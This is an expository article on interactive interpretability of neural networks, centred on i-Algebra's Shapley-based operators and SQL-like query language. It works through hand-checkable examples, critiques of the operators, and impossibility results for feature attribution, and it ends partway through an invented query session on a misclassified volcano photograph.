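# Interactive interpretability of deep networks: querying, comparing and revising model behaviour with composable operators

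## What a static explanation leaves unanswered

In interactive interpretability, a person asks a series of questions about a neural network and gets a new explanation for each. It is more common to compute one explanation per output in a fixed form, usually a heat map laid over an image. Much of this work concerns classifiers, models that assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. A deep network classifies an input in stages called layers. Each layer transforms the numbers from the previous layer, and the last layer outputs a score for each class. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations.

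VGG-16, a classifier trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet, gave "sandbar" as its first choice for a photograph of a volcano. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) made one heat map for the wrong label and another for the right one. Their method starts from the activations of a late layer, a stack of grids that each record how strongly one learned detector responded at each position in the image. For a chosen class, the method weights each grid by how much the class score would rise, on average, with a small increase in one of the grid's values. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. The "sandbar" map highlighted the foreground, and the "volcano" map highlighted the volcano. Selvaraju and colleagues attributed the error partly to ambiguity in the classes.

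Such a picture can be useful. For *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first alone and then with explanations marking the parts of each image that influenced the prediction. The number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The sample was small, and the classifier relied on a single visible cue, which is the kind of fault a highlighted region reveals best. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment with a harder test, in which people had to predict a network's output on new images. Heat maps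 helped them learn some of the image features the network was sensitive to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output.

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a heat map shows where the relevant pixels are but not how the network uses them. She gives two maps of the same dog photograph, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same.

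Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2021), in *i-Algebra*, locate the trouble elsewhere, in the way people receive explanations, which they call "ad hoc, single-shot, and static". They list four things that a user looking at a heat map often wants to know next:

- how the importance of a feature changes if other features are present or absent;
- how importance develops over the stages of the network;
- which features two inputs share that lead to similar predictions;
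- which features set two inputs apart and lead to different predictions.

For the volcano photograph, a viewer might ask whether the mountain would count for more if the foreground were blanked out, or at which layer the foreground came to dominate. The viewer might also ask what the photograph has in common with real sandbars, and how it differs from a volcano that VGG-16 classifies correctly. Existing methods can address all of these questions. Grad-CAM, for example, can be computed at any convolutional layer. But a finished map gives the viewer no way to ask them, or to ask the further questions that an answer tends to prompt.

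Later work also describes a demand for comparison. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write that users rarely ask only why a model chose a class, and that they want to know, for example, why it chose a sports car and not a convertible. Most conventional heat-map methods were not designed to show this. The claim about users is the premise of their taxonomy and rests on earlier research into how people explain things, so it is weaker evidence than a record of what users of these tools ask.

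The four questions matter in practice because inputs and training data can be tampered with. An adversarial input is one altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's guide to such attacks, cites altered images that led classifiers to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Poisoned data are training examples planted to make the trained model misbehave, often only when a trigger pattern is present. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can even craft an adversarial input whose heat map resembles that of the untouched image. Someone who has only that map may then see no sign of tampering.

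### Attribution and the Shapley value

The explanations so far are all post-hoc, meaning that an analyst computes them for a model that already exists. Rudin prefers models that people can read directly. She argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the model and make the model unnecessary, so every post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. This argument is strongest when the explanation is a second model built to imitate the first. Scores calculated from the classifier's own outputs do not imitate it, but they still lose information because they summarise its behaviour.

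The usual summary is an attribution map, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. A feature may be a pixel, a word or a spreadsheet column. To measure a feature's contribution, we need to know what the model would do without it, but an image classifier requires a value for every pixel. A baseline input, such as an all-black image, supplies values for the features treated as absent.

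The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of sharing costs among players in a game, turns this into a definite number. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their real values one at a time, and note how far the score moves at each switch. The movement depends on the order, so take the average over all orders. For *n* features, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, write the value of feature *i* as

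*s*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that excludes *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's score when the features in *S* have their real values and all others have baseline values. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Two features are enough to do the sum by hand. Take an imaginary classifier that scores images for "sandbar" from a strip of sand and a stretch of water:

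| Sand | Water | Score |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0.1 |
| present | absent | 0.5 |
| absent | present | 0.2 |
| present | present | 0.8 |

If sand comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.5, a contribution of 0.4, and water then adds 0.3. If water comes first, it adds 0.1 and sand then adds 0.6. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 0.5 for sand and 0.2 for water. Shapley values always sum to the difference between the scores of the full image and the baseline, which is 0.7 here.

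Suppose a second classifier gives the same four inputs scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8. Sand adds 0.5 in either order and water adds 0.2, so its attribution map is identical to the first model's. But removing the water lowers the first model's score from 0.8 to 0.5, and the second's only to 0.6. In the first model, sand and water reinforce each other, and the averaging has split that joint effect between them. The first follow-up question, about importance when other features are absent, therefore has different answers for the two models and cannot be answered from their shared map.

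An attribution map always depends on the baseline as well as the model, even when the baseline is unstated. With a picture of open water as the baseline (third row), the first classifier's map becomes 0.6 for sand and 0 for water, because the water no longer differs from the baseline. Similarly, a black pixel always gets zero attribution against a black baseline.

Instead of using a baseline, some methods treat a feature as absent by averaging the model's output over training examples that match the input on the features already present. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this version can credit features the model never uses. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes, and it used only three of the ten variables available. The averaging method still gave the other seven non-zero scores, while the baseline method gave them zero. Every version also requires a lot of computation.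 Two features require four evaluations of the model and twenty require more than a million, so practical tools for images estimate the values from samples.

### Tables and queries

The database ideas behind i-Algebra come from the relational model, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970. Data are stored in tables, with one row per item and one column per attribute, like the table of sandbar scores above. A small set of operators acts on these tables. Relational selection chooses rows, such as those in which water is absent. Projection chooses columns, such as the score alone. A join combines two tables by matching rows that have the same values in a common column. If the second classifier's scores were in a separate table, a join on the sand and water columns would put both models' scores side by side, making the two rows where they disagree easy to see.

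Each of these operators takes tables and returns a table, so the result of one can always be the input to another. This makes relational algebra a closed algebra. An analyst can select from a join or join two selections, and the definitions of the individual operators determine what the combined query means.

Analysts usually write such requests in SQL, the standard database language. The line `select score from results where water = 'absent'` returns 0.1 and 0.5, so sand adds 0.4 when there is no water. In SQL, `select` lists the columns and `where` picks the rows. This is a declarative query, meaning that the analyst specifies the result and the system determines how to compute it. A program for the same job would spell out how to open the table, go through the rows, test each one and keep the scores that pass. The query is shorter, and it stays valid if the system later switches to a faster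 method.

### Dashboards before i-Algebra

Interactive tools for inspecting models existed before anyone defined an algebra for them. Google researchers built two of the best known. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a visual interface for editing a data point and rerunning the model, finding the most similar data point with a different prediction, plotting the score across a feature's range, and comparing two models. In one example, a network uses census records to predict whether a person has a high income. It gave one person with capital gains of $3,411 a score of 0.336 for high income. Raising the gains to $20,000 lifted the score to 0.991, yet the most similar person whom the network classed as a high earner had no capital gains. Plotting the score across the range of capital gains showed why. Small gains lowered the score and large gains raised it,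 while having no gains did not lower it.

This took three views, each prompted by the last, a process that Zhang and colleagues found missing from heat maps. But the What-If Tool works only with a model's inputs and outputs, so it cannot answer questions about layers. For images, users can swap in another picture but cannot plot the effect of a feature. Wexler and colleagues had also hoped to reach journalists and activists, but found in testing that needing a trained model and a dataset limited the audience to people with some machine learning experience.

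The Language Interpretability Tool, or LIT, brought the same style of work to text models and added some views of their internals. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020), in *The Language Interpretability Tool*, used it to test how well a classifier of film reviews handled negation. The classifier got all 56 test sentences containing "not" right. For one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", an attribution map marked "not" and "ultimate" as important. Deleting "not" produced a strongly positive prediction, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" produced a mildly positive one. This suggests that the classifier was responding to the combination of words, not just to "not". LIT also shows two models or two inputs side by side, and its interface could handle about 10,000 examples at once.

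LIT is still in use, and Google's *Using LIT with Gemma* teaches developers to debug prompts for the Gemma language model with it. PAIR's project page now calls it the *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, and it supports images and tabular data as well as text.

Both tools offer many views but no general language for combining them. A selection in one LIT panel updates the others, and the What-If Tool can use similarity to a chosen data point as a new chart axis, but users mostly have to combine results themselves, by clicking and remembering. The census investigation has no written form that a colleague could rerun on a different person or model. LIT's declarative component only describes what data a model accepts and returns, so that the right panels appear. Errudite, an earlier tool for analysing the errors of text models, had its own small language for transforming text.

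*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) treated existing explanation methods as composable parts and proposed a grammar for combining them. In one of its interfaces, users can point at a detector inside an image network to see a map of where it responded. However, the grammar is a guide for interface designers and does not give users a language for asking questions.

### The case for an algebra

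i-Algebra is an attempt to supply that language, with five operators built on attribution maps and an SQL-like notation for combining them. The case for it rests on three claims, and any one of them could hold while the others fail.

One claim is that a small set of operators covers many questions. Answering the four follow-up questions is only a minimum test of this, because Zhang and colleagues chose them. A fairer test is whether the operators can also answer questions that arise in other people's work.

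The operators must also combine with a defined meaning. Relational algebra sets a high standard because every operator takes tables and returns a table. An operator that takes an image and returns an attribution map does not automatically meet that standard, because the map is a different kind of object and the next operator needs a rule for handling it.

The last claim is that people do better with the operators than with a single map. Zhang and colleagues say i-Algebra lets non-expert users explore a model easily, and they tested it on paid online workers. If that holds up, i-Algebra would be unusual. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed interfaces to the internals of neural networks and found that most serve expert auditors and few support lay users.

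## Five operators built on Shapley values

Zhang and colleagues define five operators. Identity returns the ordinary attribution map of an input. Projection restricts the map to part of the input, such as a region of an image, and selection computes the map at a chosen layer. Join is meant to highlight the features that two inputs share, and anti-join the features that set them apart. The names come from relational algebra, but the operators correspond only loosely to the database operations, in which projection picks columns and selection picks rows.

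The i-Algebra paper illustrates the operators with photographs, where nobody can check a score by hand. A small made-up model is easier to follow. It has three features and the output

*f*(*x*) = 2·*x*₁ + 4·*x*₂·*x*₃

Feature 1 contributes on its own, while features 2 and 3 contribute only together. The input to explain is *x* = (1, 1, 1), with an output of 6. The comparison input is *x*′ = (1, 1, 0), with an output of 2. The baseline *b* is (0, 0, 0), with an output of 0. The calculations with this model are not from the i-Algebra paper.

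### Identity

The identity operator takes an input, a baseline and a model, and it works by building hybrid inputs. For any set *S* of features, let *x*[*S*] be the input that has the values of *x* for the features in *S* and the values of *b* for all the others. With *n* features, the score of feature *i* is

φᵢ(*x*; *b*, *f*) = (1/*n*) Σ E[ *f*(*x*[*S* ∪ {*i*}]) − *f*(*x*[*S*]) ]

The sum runs over set sizes from 0 to *n* − 1, and E is the average over all sets *S* of that size that exclude *i*. This equals the Shapley value because averaging within each size and then across sizes gives each set its weight from the factorial formula. This form is convenient for estimation by random sampling.

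In the example, feature 1 raises the output by 2 whatever else is present, so it scores 2. Feature 2 adds 4 if feature 3 is already present and nothing otherwise. Feature 3 comes before feature 2 in half of all orders, so feature 2 scores 2, and by symmetry so does feature 3. The map for *x* is (2, 2, 2), which sums to the output of 6. The map for *x*′ is (2, 0, 0), because feature 3 is absent and feature 2 adds nothing without it.

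The model 2·*x*₁ + 2·*x*₂ + 2·*x*₃ has the same map at *x*, so identity does not show the interaction, just as it did not for the two sandbar classifiers. Zhang and colleagues describe *f* as a function that returns a class, but the formula subtracts one value of *f* from another, so *f* must return a number, such as the score for one class. They do not specify which class, and the choice matters a great deal for a misclassified photograph, as with the two maps of the volcano.

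### Projection

Projection zooms in on a window *w*, a set of features that the user picks. The formula is the same as for identity, except that *S* contains only features from the window and everything outside stays at the baseline:

Π(*x*, *w*)ᵢ = (1/|*w*|) Σ E[ *f*(*x*[*S* ∪ {*i*}]) − *f*(*x*[*S*]) ] if *i* is in *w*, and 0 if it is not

With a window of features 1 and 2, the scores are (2, 0). Feature 1 keeps its score, but feature 2 drops from 2 to 0 because the projection has removed the feature it interacts with. This answers one of the follow-up questions, how importance changes when other features are absent, and shows an interaction that the identity map did not show.

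Projection gives the same map as blanking out everything outside the window and then applying identity. Here, blanking out feature 3 turns *x* into *x*′, whose map is (2, 0, 0). A user who projects onto a dog's face therefore gets an explanation for a picture of a face on a black background. To find out what the face contributed in the original photograph, the user would have to keep the surroundings at their real values. With feature 3 held at 1, feature 2 scores 4 rather than 0. Zhang and colleagues call the result of projection "local importance", which could describe either calculation.

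A zero in a projected map is also ambiguous. The feature may lie outside the window, like feature 3, or inside the window but have no effect, like feature 2.

### Selection

Selection is for following a prediction through the network. To produce a map at layer *l*, Zhang and colleagues cut the network off after that layer, attach the output layer directly and retrain the linear connections between the two. If *f*ₗ is the resulting network, the operator is

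σ(*x*, *l*)ᵢ = φᵢ(*x*; *b*, *f*ₗ)

The map explains *f*ₗ, a new model that passes the activations at layer *l* to weights introduced in the retraining instead of to the original network's later layers.

Suppose the example model is a network whose first layer passes on the three features and whose second layer multiplies features 2 and 3. Cutting the network after the first layer leaves only a linear output layer, which cannot multiply features. If the retraining data contain all eight combinations of zeros and ones equally often, the best least-squares fit is 2·*x*₁ + 2·*x*₂ + 2·*x*₃ − 1. Its map for *x* is (2, 2, 2), the same as the full model's. A user comparing the two maps might conclude that the second layer changes nothing, even though it multiplies features 2 and 3. The maps differ only for the other input, *x*′, where the map is (2, 2, 0) after the first layer and (2, 0, 0) for the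 full model.

The retraining data also affect the result. If feature 3 equals 1 in nine out of ten examples, independently of the other features, the new model's weight on feature 2 rises from 2 to 3.6. The map for *x* becomes (2, 3.6, 2), even though the original model has not changed.

Researchers call a retrained readout of this kind a linear probe. It measures what a linear layer could extract from the activations, but the original network may not use that information, or may use it differently. Zhang and colleagues show maps at three successive depths of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and observe that the model's attention gradually settles on the main object. They may be right, but probes on later layers usually classify better, and that alone might explain why their maps settle on the object. Grad-CAM at a middle layer avoids this problem because it keeps the original later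 layers and explains the original score.

### Join

Join takes two inputs of the same class and returns a weighted average of their identity maps:

(*x* ⋈ *x*′)ᵢ = ε·φᵢ(*x*; *b*, *f*) + (1 − ε)·φᵢ(*x*′; *b*, *f*)

The weight ε lies between 0 and 1, and the paper's illustrations use 0.5. In the example, averaging (2, 2, 2) and (2, 0, 0) gives (2, 1, 1). Features 2 and 3 therefore appear partly shared, although neither contributes to the output for *x*′.

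This happens because the operator averages the scores instead of intersecting them. A large average cannot establish that a feature is important for both inputs, although Zhang and colleagues write that it tends to indicate this. A feature that scores 4 for one input and 0 for the other would outrank a feature that scores 1.5 for both. Scores of 3 and −3 would cancel out, so the map would show nothing for that feature. Taking the smaller of the two scores is closer to what "shared" means and gives (2, 0, 0) here, although negative scores would need a separate rule.

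### Anti-join

Anti-join takes two inputs from different classes and uses each as the baseline for the other. The result is a pair of maps:

(*x* ◇ *x*′)ᵢ = ( φᵢ(*x*; *x*′, *f*), φᵢ(*x*′; *x*, *f*) )

The example inputs differ only in feature 3, which accounts for the whole gap between outputs of 6 and 2. The maps are (0, 0, 4) and (0, 0, −4). This is the best-justified comparison, because the baseline is what the user wants to compare with. But a feature can score 0 and still matter. Without feature 2, the change in feature 3 would not have affected the output.

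The second map is the first with its signs reversed, as long as both use the same output score and exact Shapley values. Switching features one at a time turns *x*′ into *x*, and undoing the switches in reverse order passes through the same hybrid inputs, so each gain in one direction is an equal loss in the other. The pair therefore contains no more information than either map alone, although software that displays only positive scores would show two different pictures. The second map would add information if it explained a different output, such as the "frog" score where the first explained the "ship" score.

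### Anti-join with two models

Zhang and colleagues extend anti-join to a single input and two models, *f* and *f*′. They keep the Shapley average but replace the difference inside it with

*f*(*x*[*S* ∪ {*i*}]) − *f*′(*x*[*S*])

The following test, which is not in their paper, suggests that the formula does not do what they intend. The formula adds the feature and swaps the model in one step, so each score is the feature's ordinary contribution to *f* plus the average gap between the two models on partly blanked inputs. That gap is not a contribution of the feature.

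Let *f*′ = *f* + 1. The two models respond identically to every feature, but each feature's score drops by 1, so the map changes from (2, 2, 2) to (1, 1, 1). A fourth feature that neither model used would score −1. An offset like this can be harmless in a classifier, since adding 1 to every class score doesn't change which class scores highest. The formula also fails when a user compares a model with itself, returning the ordinary attribution map instead of the expected zeros.

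The obvious alternative is to compute a Shapley map for each model and subtract one from the other. The table compares the two methods at *x* = (1, 1, 1).

| Second model *f*′ | Printed formula | Map of *f* minus map of *f*′ |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | (2, 2, 2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| *f* + 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 2·*x*₁ + 4·*x*₂ | (1.33, 2, 0) | (0, −2, 2) |

The models in the last row really do differ. Both return 6, but the second ignores feature 3. The printed formula gives feature 3 a score of 0 and feature 1 a score of 1.33, although both models treat feature 1 the same way. Subtraction gives no difference for feature 1 and opposite differences for the other two.

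Subtraction also cancels any constant gap between two models, so the map can show only zeros even when their outputs differ. Reporting the gap at the baseline next to the map would fix this. Zhang and colleagues used the two-model anti-join in a user study on conflicting classifiers. If their software followed the printed formula, participants saw maps that mixed one model's ordinary attributions with the general gap between the two models.

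### Weaknesses that the operators inherit

Every operator computes at least one Shapley map, so its result depends on the choice of baseline. Zhang and colleagues give an all-zero vector as their example, which for most images means black. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call a zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and recommend a blurred or average image. In the running example, a baseline of 0.5 for every feature changes the identity map from (2, 2, 2) to (1, 1.5, 1.5), so features 2 and 3 now outrank feature 1. Sarpong and Commey don't consider this a fault in itself, because changing the baseline changes the question being asked. They object when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present one result as the only correct one. A blurred baseline is awkward for projection, however, because it leaves a blurred version of everything outside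 the window, which the model may still recognise.

The hybrid inputs are another weakness. Photographs used to train a classifier rarely have scattered pixels blacked out, and anti-join produces patchworks of two photographs. A model's response to such images may reveal little about its response to real ones, and dishonest developers can exploit this difference. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack on SHAP, widely used software for Shapley attributions, in which a model discriminates on real records but not on the artificial ones that SHAP creates, so the explanations look harmless. Some methods replace the missing parts with realistic content from a generative model, but then someone has to check that model too.

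Estimating Shapley values from samples adds error, but exact computation is NP-hard in general (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026), so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. In the example, feature 2 adds either 4 or 0 with equal probability, so a single sample has a standard deviation of 2. A hundred samples reduce the standard error to 0.2, a tenth of the true score, and halving that error takes four hundred samples.

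ResNet50 usually takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 pixels. With two model evaluations per sample and a hundred samples per pixel, one map would take about ten million evaluations. Grouping pixels into patches or reusing evaluations greatly reduces this number. Zhang and colleagues cite faster approximations, but they don't report the number of samples or the error in their maps. Sampling error is a particular problem when comparing maps. If the scores in two maps have independent standard errors of 0.2, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.28, and that difference may be much smaller than either score.

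Join and anti-join also compare images pixel by pixel. If one horse stands on the left of its photograph and another on the right, their joined map shows two faint horses and no common part. The paper illustrates both operators with CIFAR10, a collection of tiny photographs in which the object usually fills most of the frame, so the problem is less visible. It disappears when the user compares an adversarial input with the image it was made from, because the two line up exactly. For ordinary photographs, the operators would need features that correspond across images, such as "head" or "legs", and i-Algebra does not provide them.

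### The impossibility theorem

Even an exact map from a well-chosen baseline may not support the conclusions people draw from it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, any attribution method that is complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, and linear if its map for a sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Shapley values have both properties, and neural networks are easily rich enough for the result to apply.

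A simplified example uses two models with one feature, *g*(*t*) = 3*t* and *h*(*t*) = 9*t* − 6*t*², a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 3 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 3 for each. Yet a small increase in *t* from 1 raises the output of *g* and lowers that of *h*. Anyone who predicts the effect of an increase from the score alone must give the same answer for both models, and will be right about only one of them, which is no better than random guessing on average.

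This worst-case result does not imply that every map misleads, and an analyst who knows that a model is close to linear can rule out *h*. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found in experiments that attributions on image data came close to random guessing. They advise defining the question concretely and then testing it directly on the model. In the example, one extra evaluation at *t* = 1.1 distinguishes *g*, which returns 3.3, from *h*, which returns 2.64.

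*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) misreports the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot both hold, although Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy both. The paper's own result, which has a computer-checked proof, is a separate limit on ranking strongly correlated features. This limit is relevant to images because neighbouring pixels are usually strongly correlated.

### Replies and current advice

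Some researchers have responded by giving up properties the theorem assumes. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that completeness is too restrictive when combined with sensitivity, the rule that a feature the model never uses must score zero. They prove that for smooth models, under a continuity condition, any linear method that obeys both rules gives roughly the same map as multiplying each feature's change from the baseline by the output's slope with respect to that feature. The two maps can differ more when the model has greater curvature.

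They keep only linearity and build attributions from very simple functions. One version scores a feature by the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary uniformly between 0 and 1. For the running example this gives (3, 3, 3), which sums to 9 instead of the output of 6. *Prospector Heads* (2024) describes another method, designed to avoid both completeness and linearity. The theorem does not apply to such methods, but they can still fail for other reasons.

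*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) is directly relevant to interactive tools. It defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other data that the user could not have ruled out from the prediction and everything they already knew about the model, such as that it is a decision tree. By this definition, SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. SHAP values for an input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input, so a deep enough tree can match any finite set of predictions elsewhere and still produce the same SHAP values.

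The negative result also holds for any finite number of explanations, so asking for more maps does not help by itself. A better display does not help either, since it cannot add information that the map lacks. The result carries over to i-Algebra only in part, because the theorems cover tabular data and explanations at randomly drawn points, and they concern what a user can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave probable conclusions to future work. They still consider explanations useful for exploring data and debugging code. For high-stakes uses, they recommend supplementing an explanation with facts about how complex or stable the model is. In the one-feature example, a guarantee that the slope changes slowly would rule out *h*.

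Unlike static maps, interactive tools let users change an input and run the model again. i-Algebra makes only partial use of this advantage. In its what-if analysis, users compare the attribution maps before and after a change, whereas comparing the model's outputs would give the direct evidence that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

Guarantees are easier to obtain for narrower questions. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) that SHAP values averaged over many inputs can safely identify features to drop, provided the analyst first scrambles the columns of the data, though they add that better methods exist. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024), Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg argue more generally that explanations should answer specific questions. Attribution methods are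 all meant to show which features are important, but they give very different answers, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. The paper also compares explanations to statistics such as *p*-values, which even trained scientists often misread, and concludes that many explanations require some expertise, which seems to conflict with i-Algebra's aim of serving non-experts.

Advice from 2026 differs on whether to keep using Shapley values. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, consider their use in explanation provably unrigorous and favour methods based on formal logic. Sarpong and Commey would keep attribution maps but have researchers report the choices behind them. Their ten-item checklist includes the output being explained, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the number of samples and how the display handles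 negative scores. An interactive tool could let users change many of these choices and see how much an answer depends on them.

### Definitions without Shapley values

Zhang and colleagues have an answer to many of these objections. They say they define only what each operator does, not how software computes it, and they present the Shapley formulas as one possible implementation. Another attribution method could replace Shapley values, and some of the faults above would be easy to repair. For example, join could take the smaller of two scores, and the two-model anti-join could subtract one map from the other.

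The drawback of this flexibility is that the verbal definitions are too loose to determine a single answer. "The most informative features shared by *x* and *x*′" fits both (2, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0), and "local importance" within a window of features 1 and 2 fits both (2, 0) and (2, 4). Two implementations of i-Algebra could therefore return different maps for the same query, and the definitions would not determine which was right. In a database, by contrast, the definition of a join determines which rows are returned.

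## Composing operators into a query language

i-Algebra gives each operator a short written form that resembles SQL, so users can save a query and rerun it on another image. Zhang and colleagues define five basic statements, in which *f* is the model, *x* and *x*′ are inputs, *l* is the number of a layer and *w* is a window:

| Statement | Operator | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| `select * from f(x)` | identity | the ordinary map of *x* |
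| `select l from f(x)` | selection | the map at layer *l* |
| `select * from f(x) where w` | projection | the map within window *w* |
| `select * from f(x) join (select * from f(x'))` | join | what *x* and *x*′ share |
| `select * from f(x) left join (select * from f(x'))` | anti-join | what sets *x* and *x*′ apart |

Some text versions of the paper show the letter *l* after `select` as the digit 1. The error is easy to miss because `select 1` is also valid SQL, which returns 1 for every row.

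Users combine these statements into longer ones. For example, `select l from f(x) where w` returns the map at layer *l* within window *w*, and both halves of a join can name a layer. To compare two models on one input, the user changes the model but not the input in the second half of an anti-join.

### What an SQL user would expect

In i-Algebra, the query `select l from f(x) where w` recalculates the scores of the features it keeps. An SQL user would expect it to return part of a table, with one row per feature and one column per layer, and leave the scores unchanged. With the earlier example model, 2·*x*₁ + 4·*x*₂·*x*₃, restricting the map (2, 2, 2) to features 1 and 2 lowers feature 2's score from 2 to 0. The asterisk is also misleading, because it returns only the map of the full model instead of every column, as it would in SQL.

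The keyword `left join` is even further from its usual meaning. In SQL, it keeps every row of the left table and attaches any matching rows from the right table, so an SQL user would expect the result to include what the two inputs share. i-Algebra uses it for its anti-join, which is meant to leave that out. A database anti-join returns the rows of one table that have no match in the other, but SQL users don't write it as a plain `left join`. Zhang and colleagues also confuse join with anti-join at one point, describing a join of two layer maps as highlighting the features that discriminate between the inputs.

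Someone who knows SQL therefore recognises the word order but has to learn new meanings for the words. Mistakes are hard to notice because a misunderstood query returns a plausible heat map rather than an error message. The resemblance neither helps nor confuses people who have never used SQL.

The statements also cannot specify the baseline, the class to explain or the weight ε in a join, so two people can run the same statement and get different maps. `where` accepts only a window that the user has chosen, not a condition such as "score above 1".

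### Rules for combining operators

Zhang and colleagues present their composition rules as properties that an implementation should have, and do not prove them. One rule is that selection and projection must commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. With Shapley values they do commute. Selection replaces the model *f* with the shortened network *f*ₗ, while projection restricts which features can switch from their baseline values to their real ones. In either order, the score of a feature *i* in the window is

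(1/|*w*|) Σ E[ *f*ₗ(*x*[*S* ∪ {*i*}]) − *f*ₗ(*x*[*S*]) ]

where *S* contains only features from the window. This assumes that the software trains *f*ₗ once, on ordinary images. If it retrained the output layer on images with everything outside the window blanked out, the order could matter.

Two successive selections reduce to the one at the lower layer. Cutting a network after layer 4 and then after layer 2 gives the same result as cutting it only after layer 2. The reverse order is undefined, because a network that ends at layer 2 has no layer 4. The paper gives no rule for combining two projections, though keeping the features that lie in both windows would be the natural choice.

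Combining a join with an anti-join is undefined. An anti-join of three inputs is allowed and should show what sets each input apart from the other two. But the paper gives no formula for it, and each input would have two possible baselines.

### Why the algebra is not closed

i-Algebra is not a closed algebra, because its operators take inputs such as images but return attribution maps, or a pair of maps in the case of anti-join. A map may have the same dimensions as an image, so software could feed it back into the model, but the answer would be meaningless. If the map (2, 2, 2) goes back into the identity operator, for instance, the result is (4, 8, 8), which explains the model's response to an image that nobody supplied.

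Selection returns a map, so projection cannot act on its result as the notation Π_w(σ_l(x)) suggests. The combination works only if the software first collects the settings, here a shortened model and a window, and then calculates a single map. After a join or an anti-join, there are no settings left to change. These two operators cannot be combined with each other either, because an anti-join needs an image as its baseline and a join returns an average of two maps.

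As a result, a user who has found the features that ten photographs of huskies share cannot then ask which of those a misclassified husky lacks. In a database, the equivalent would be a nested query. REASONX, a later tool based on logical constraints, does have a closed algebra, and some tools for language models give each operation typed inputs and outputs so that software can reject combinations that make no sense.

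### Three kinds of analysis

Zhang and colleagues describe three ways of using sequences of queries. One is drill-down analysis, in which the user applies projections, selections or both to one input to find the part of the image or the stage of the network responsible for an error. For example, a user might request the maps at layers 2, 3 and 4, then look at one region at layer 3.

Comparative analysis uses joins and anti-joins between the input being investigated and a set of reference inputs. If a model has mistaken a ship for a frog, the user might compare the photograph of the ship with several photographs of frogs. In what-if analysis, the user changes the input and repeats a query. The user can blank out part of the image, replace part of it with part of another image, or scale, rotate or shift the image.

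### A session on a misclassified photograph

The following session is invented, with a model simple enough to check by hand. A photograph *x* shows a volcano behind a sandy shore. The user treats the sand, the water and the mountain as three features, each equal to 1 when visible and 0 when blacked out. The model's output is its "sandbar" score minus its "volcano" score:

*f* = sand + 4·sand·water − 3·mountain

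The classifier's first layer passes on the three features, and its second multiplies sand by water. The output for *x* is 2, so the classifier wrongly labels it "sandbar". The reference photograph *x*′ shows a volcano across open water, with no sand. Its output is −3, so the classifier correctly labels it "volcano". The maps below list the scores for sand, water and mountain in that order.

| Query | Answer | Next question |
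|---|---|---|
| `select * from f(x)` | (3, 2, −3) | Does water alone suggest a sandbar? |
| `select * from f(x) where {water}` | (0, 0, 0) | Does the water matter only with the sand? |
| `select * from f(x) where {sand, water}` | (3, 2, 0) | At what stage does the model combine them? |
| `select 1 from f(x) where {water}` | (0, 2, 0) | How does *x* differ from a volcano the model gets right? |
| `select * from f(x) left join (select * from f(x'))` | (5, 0, 0) and (−5, 0, 0) | Would *x* be classified correctly without the water? |
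| `select * from f(x2)`, where `x2` is *x* with the water blacked out | (1, 0, −3) | Do other photographs have the same problem? |

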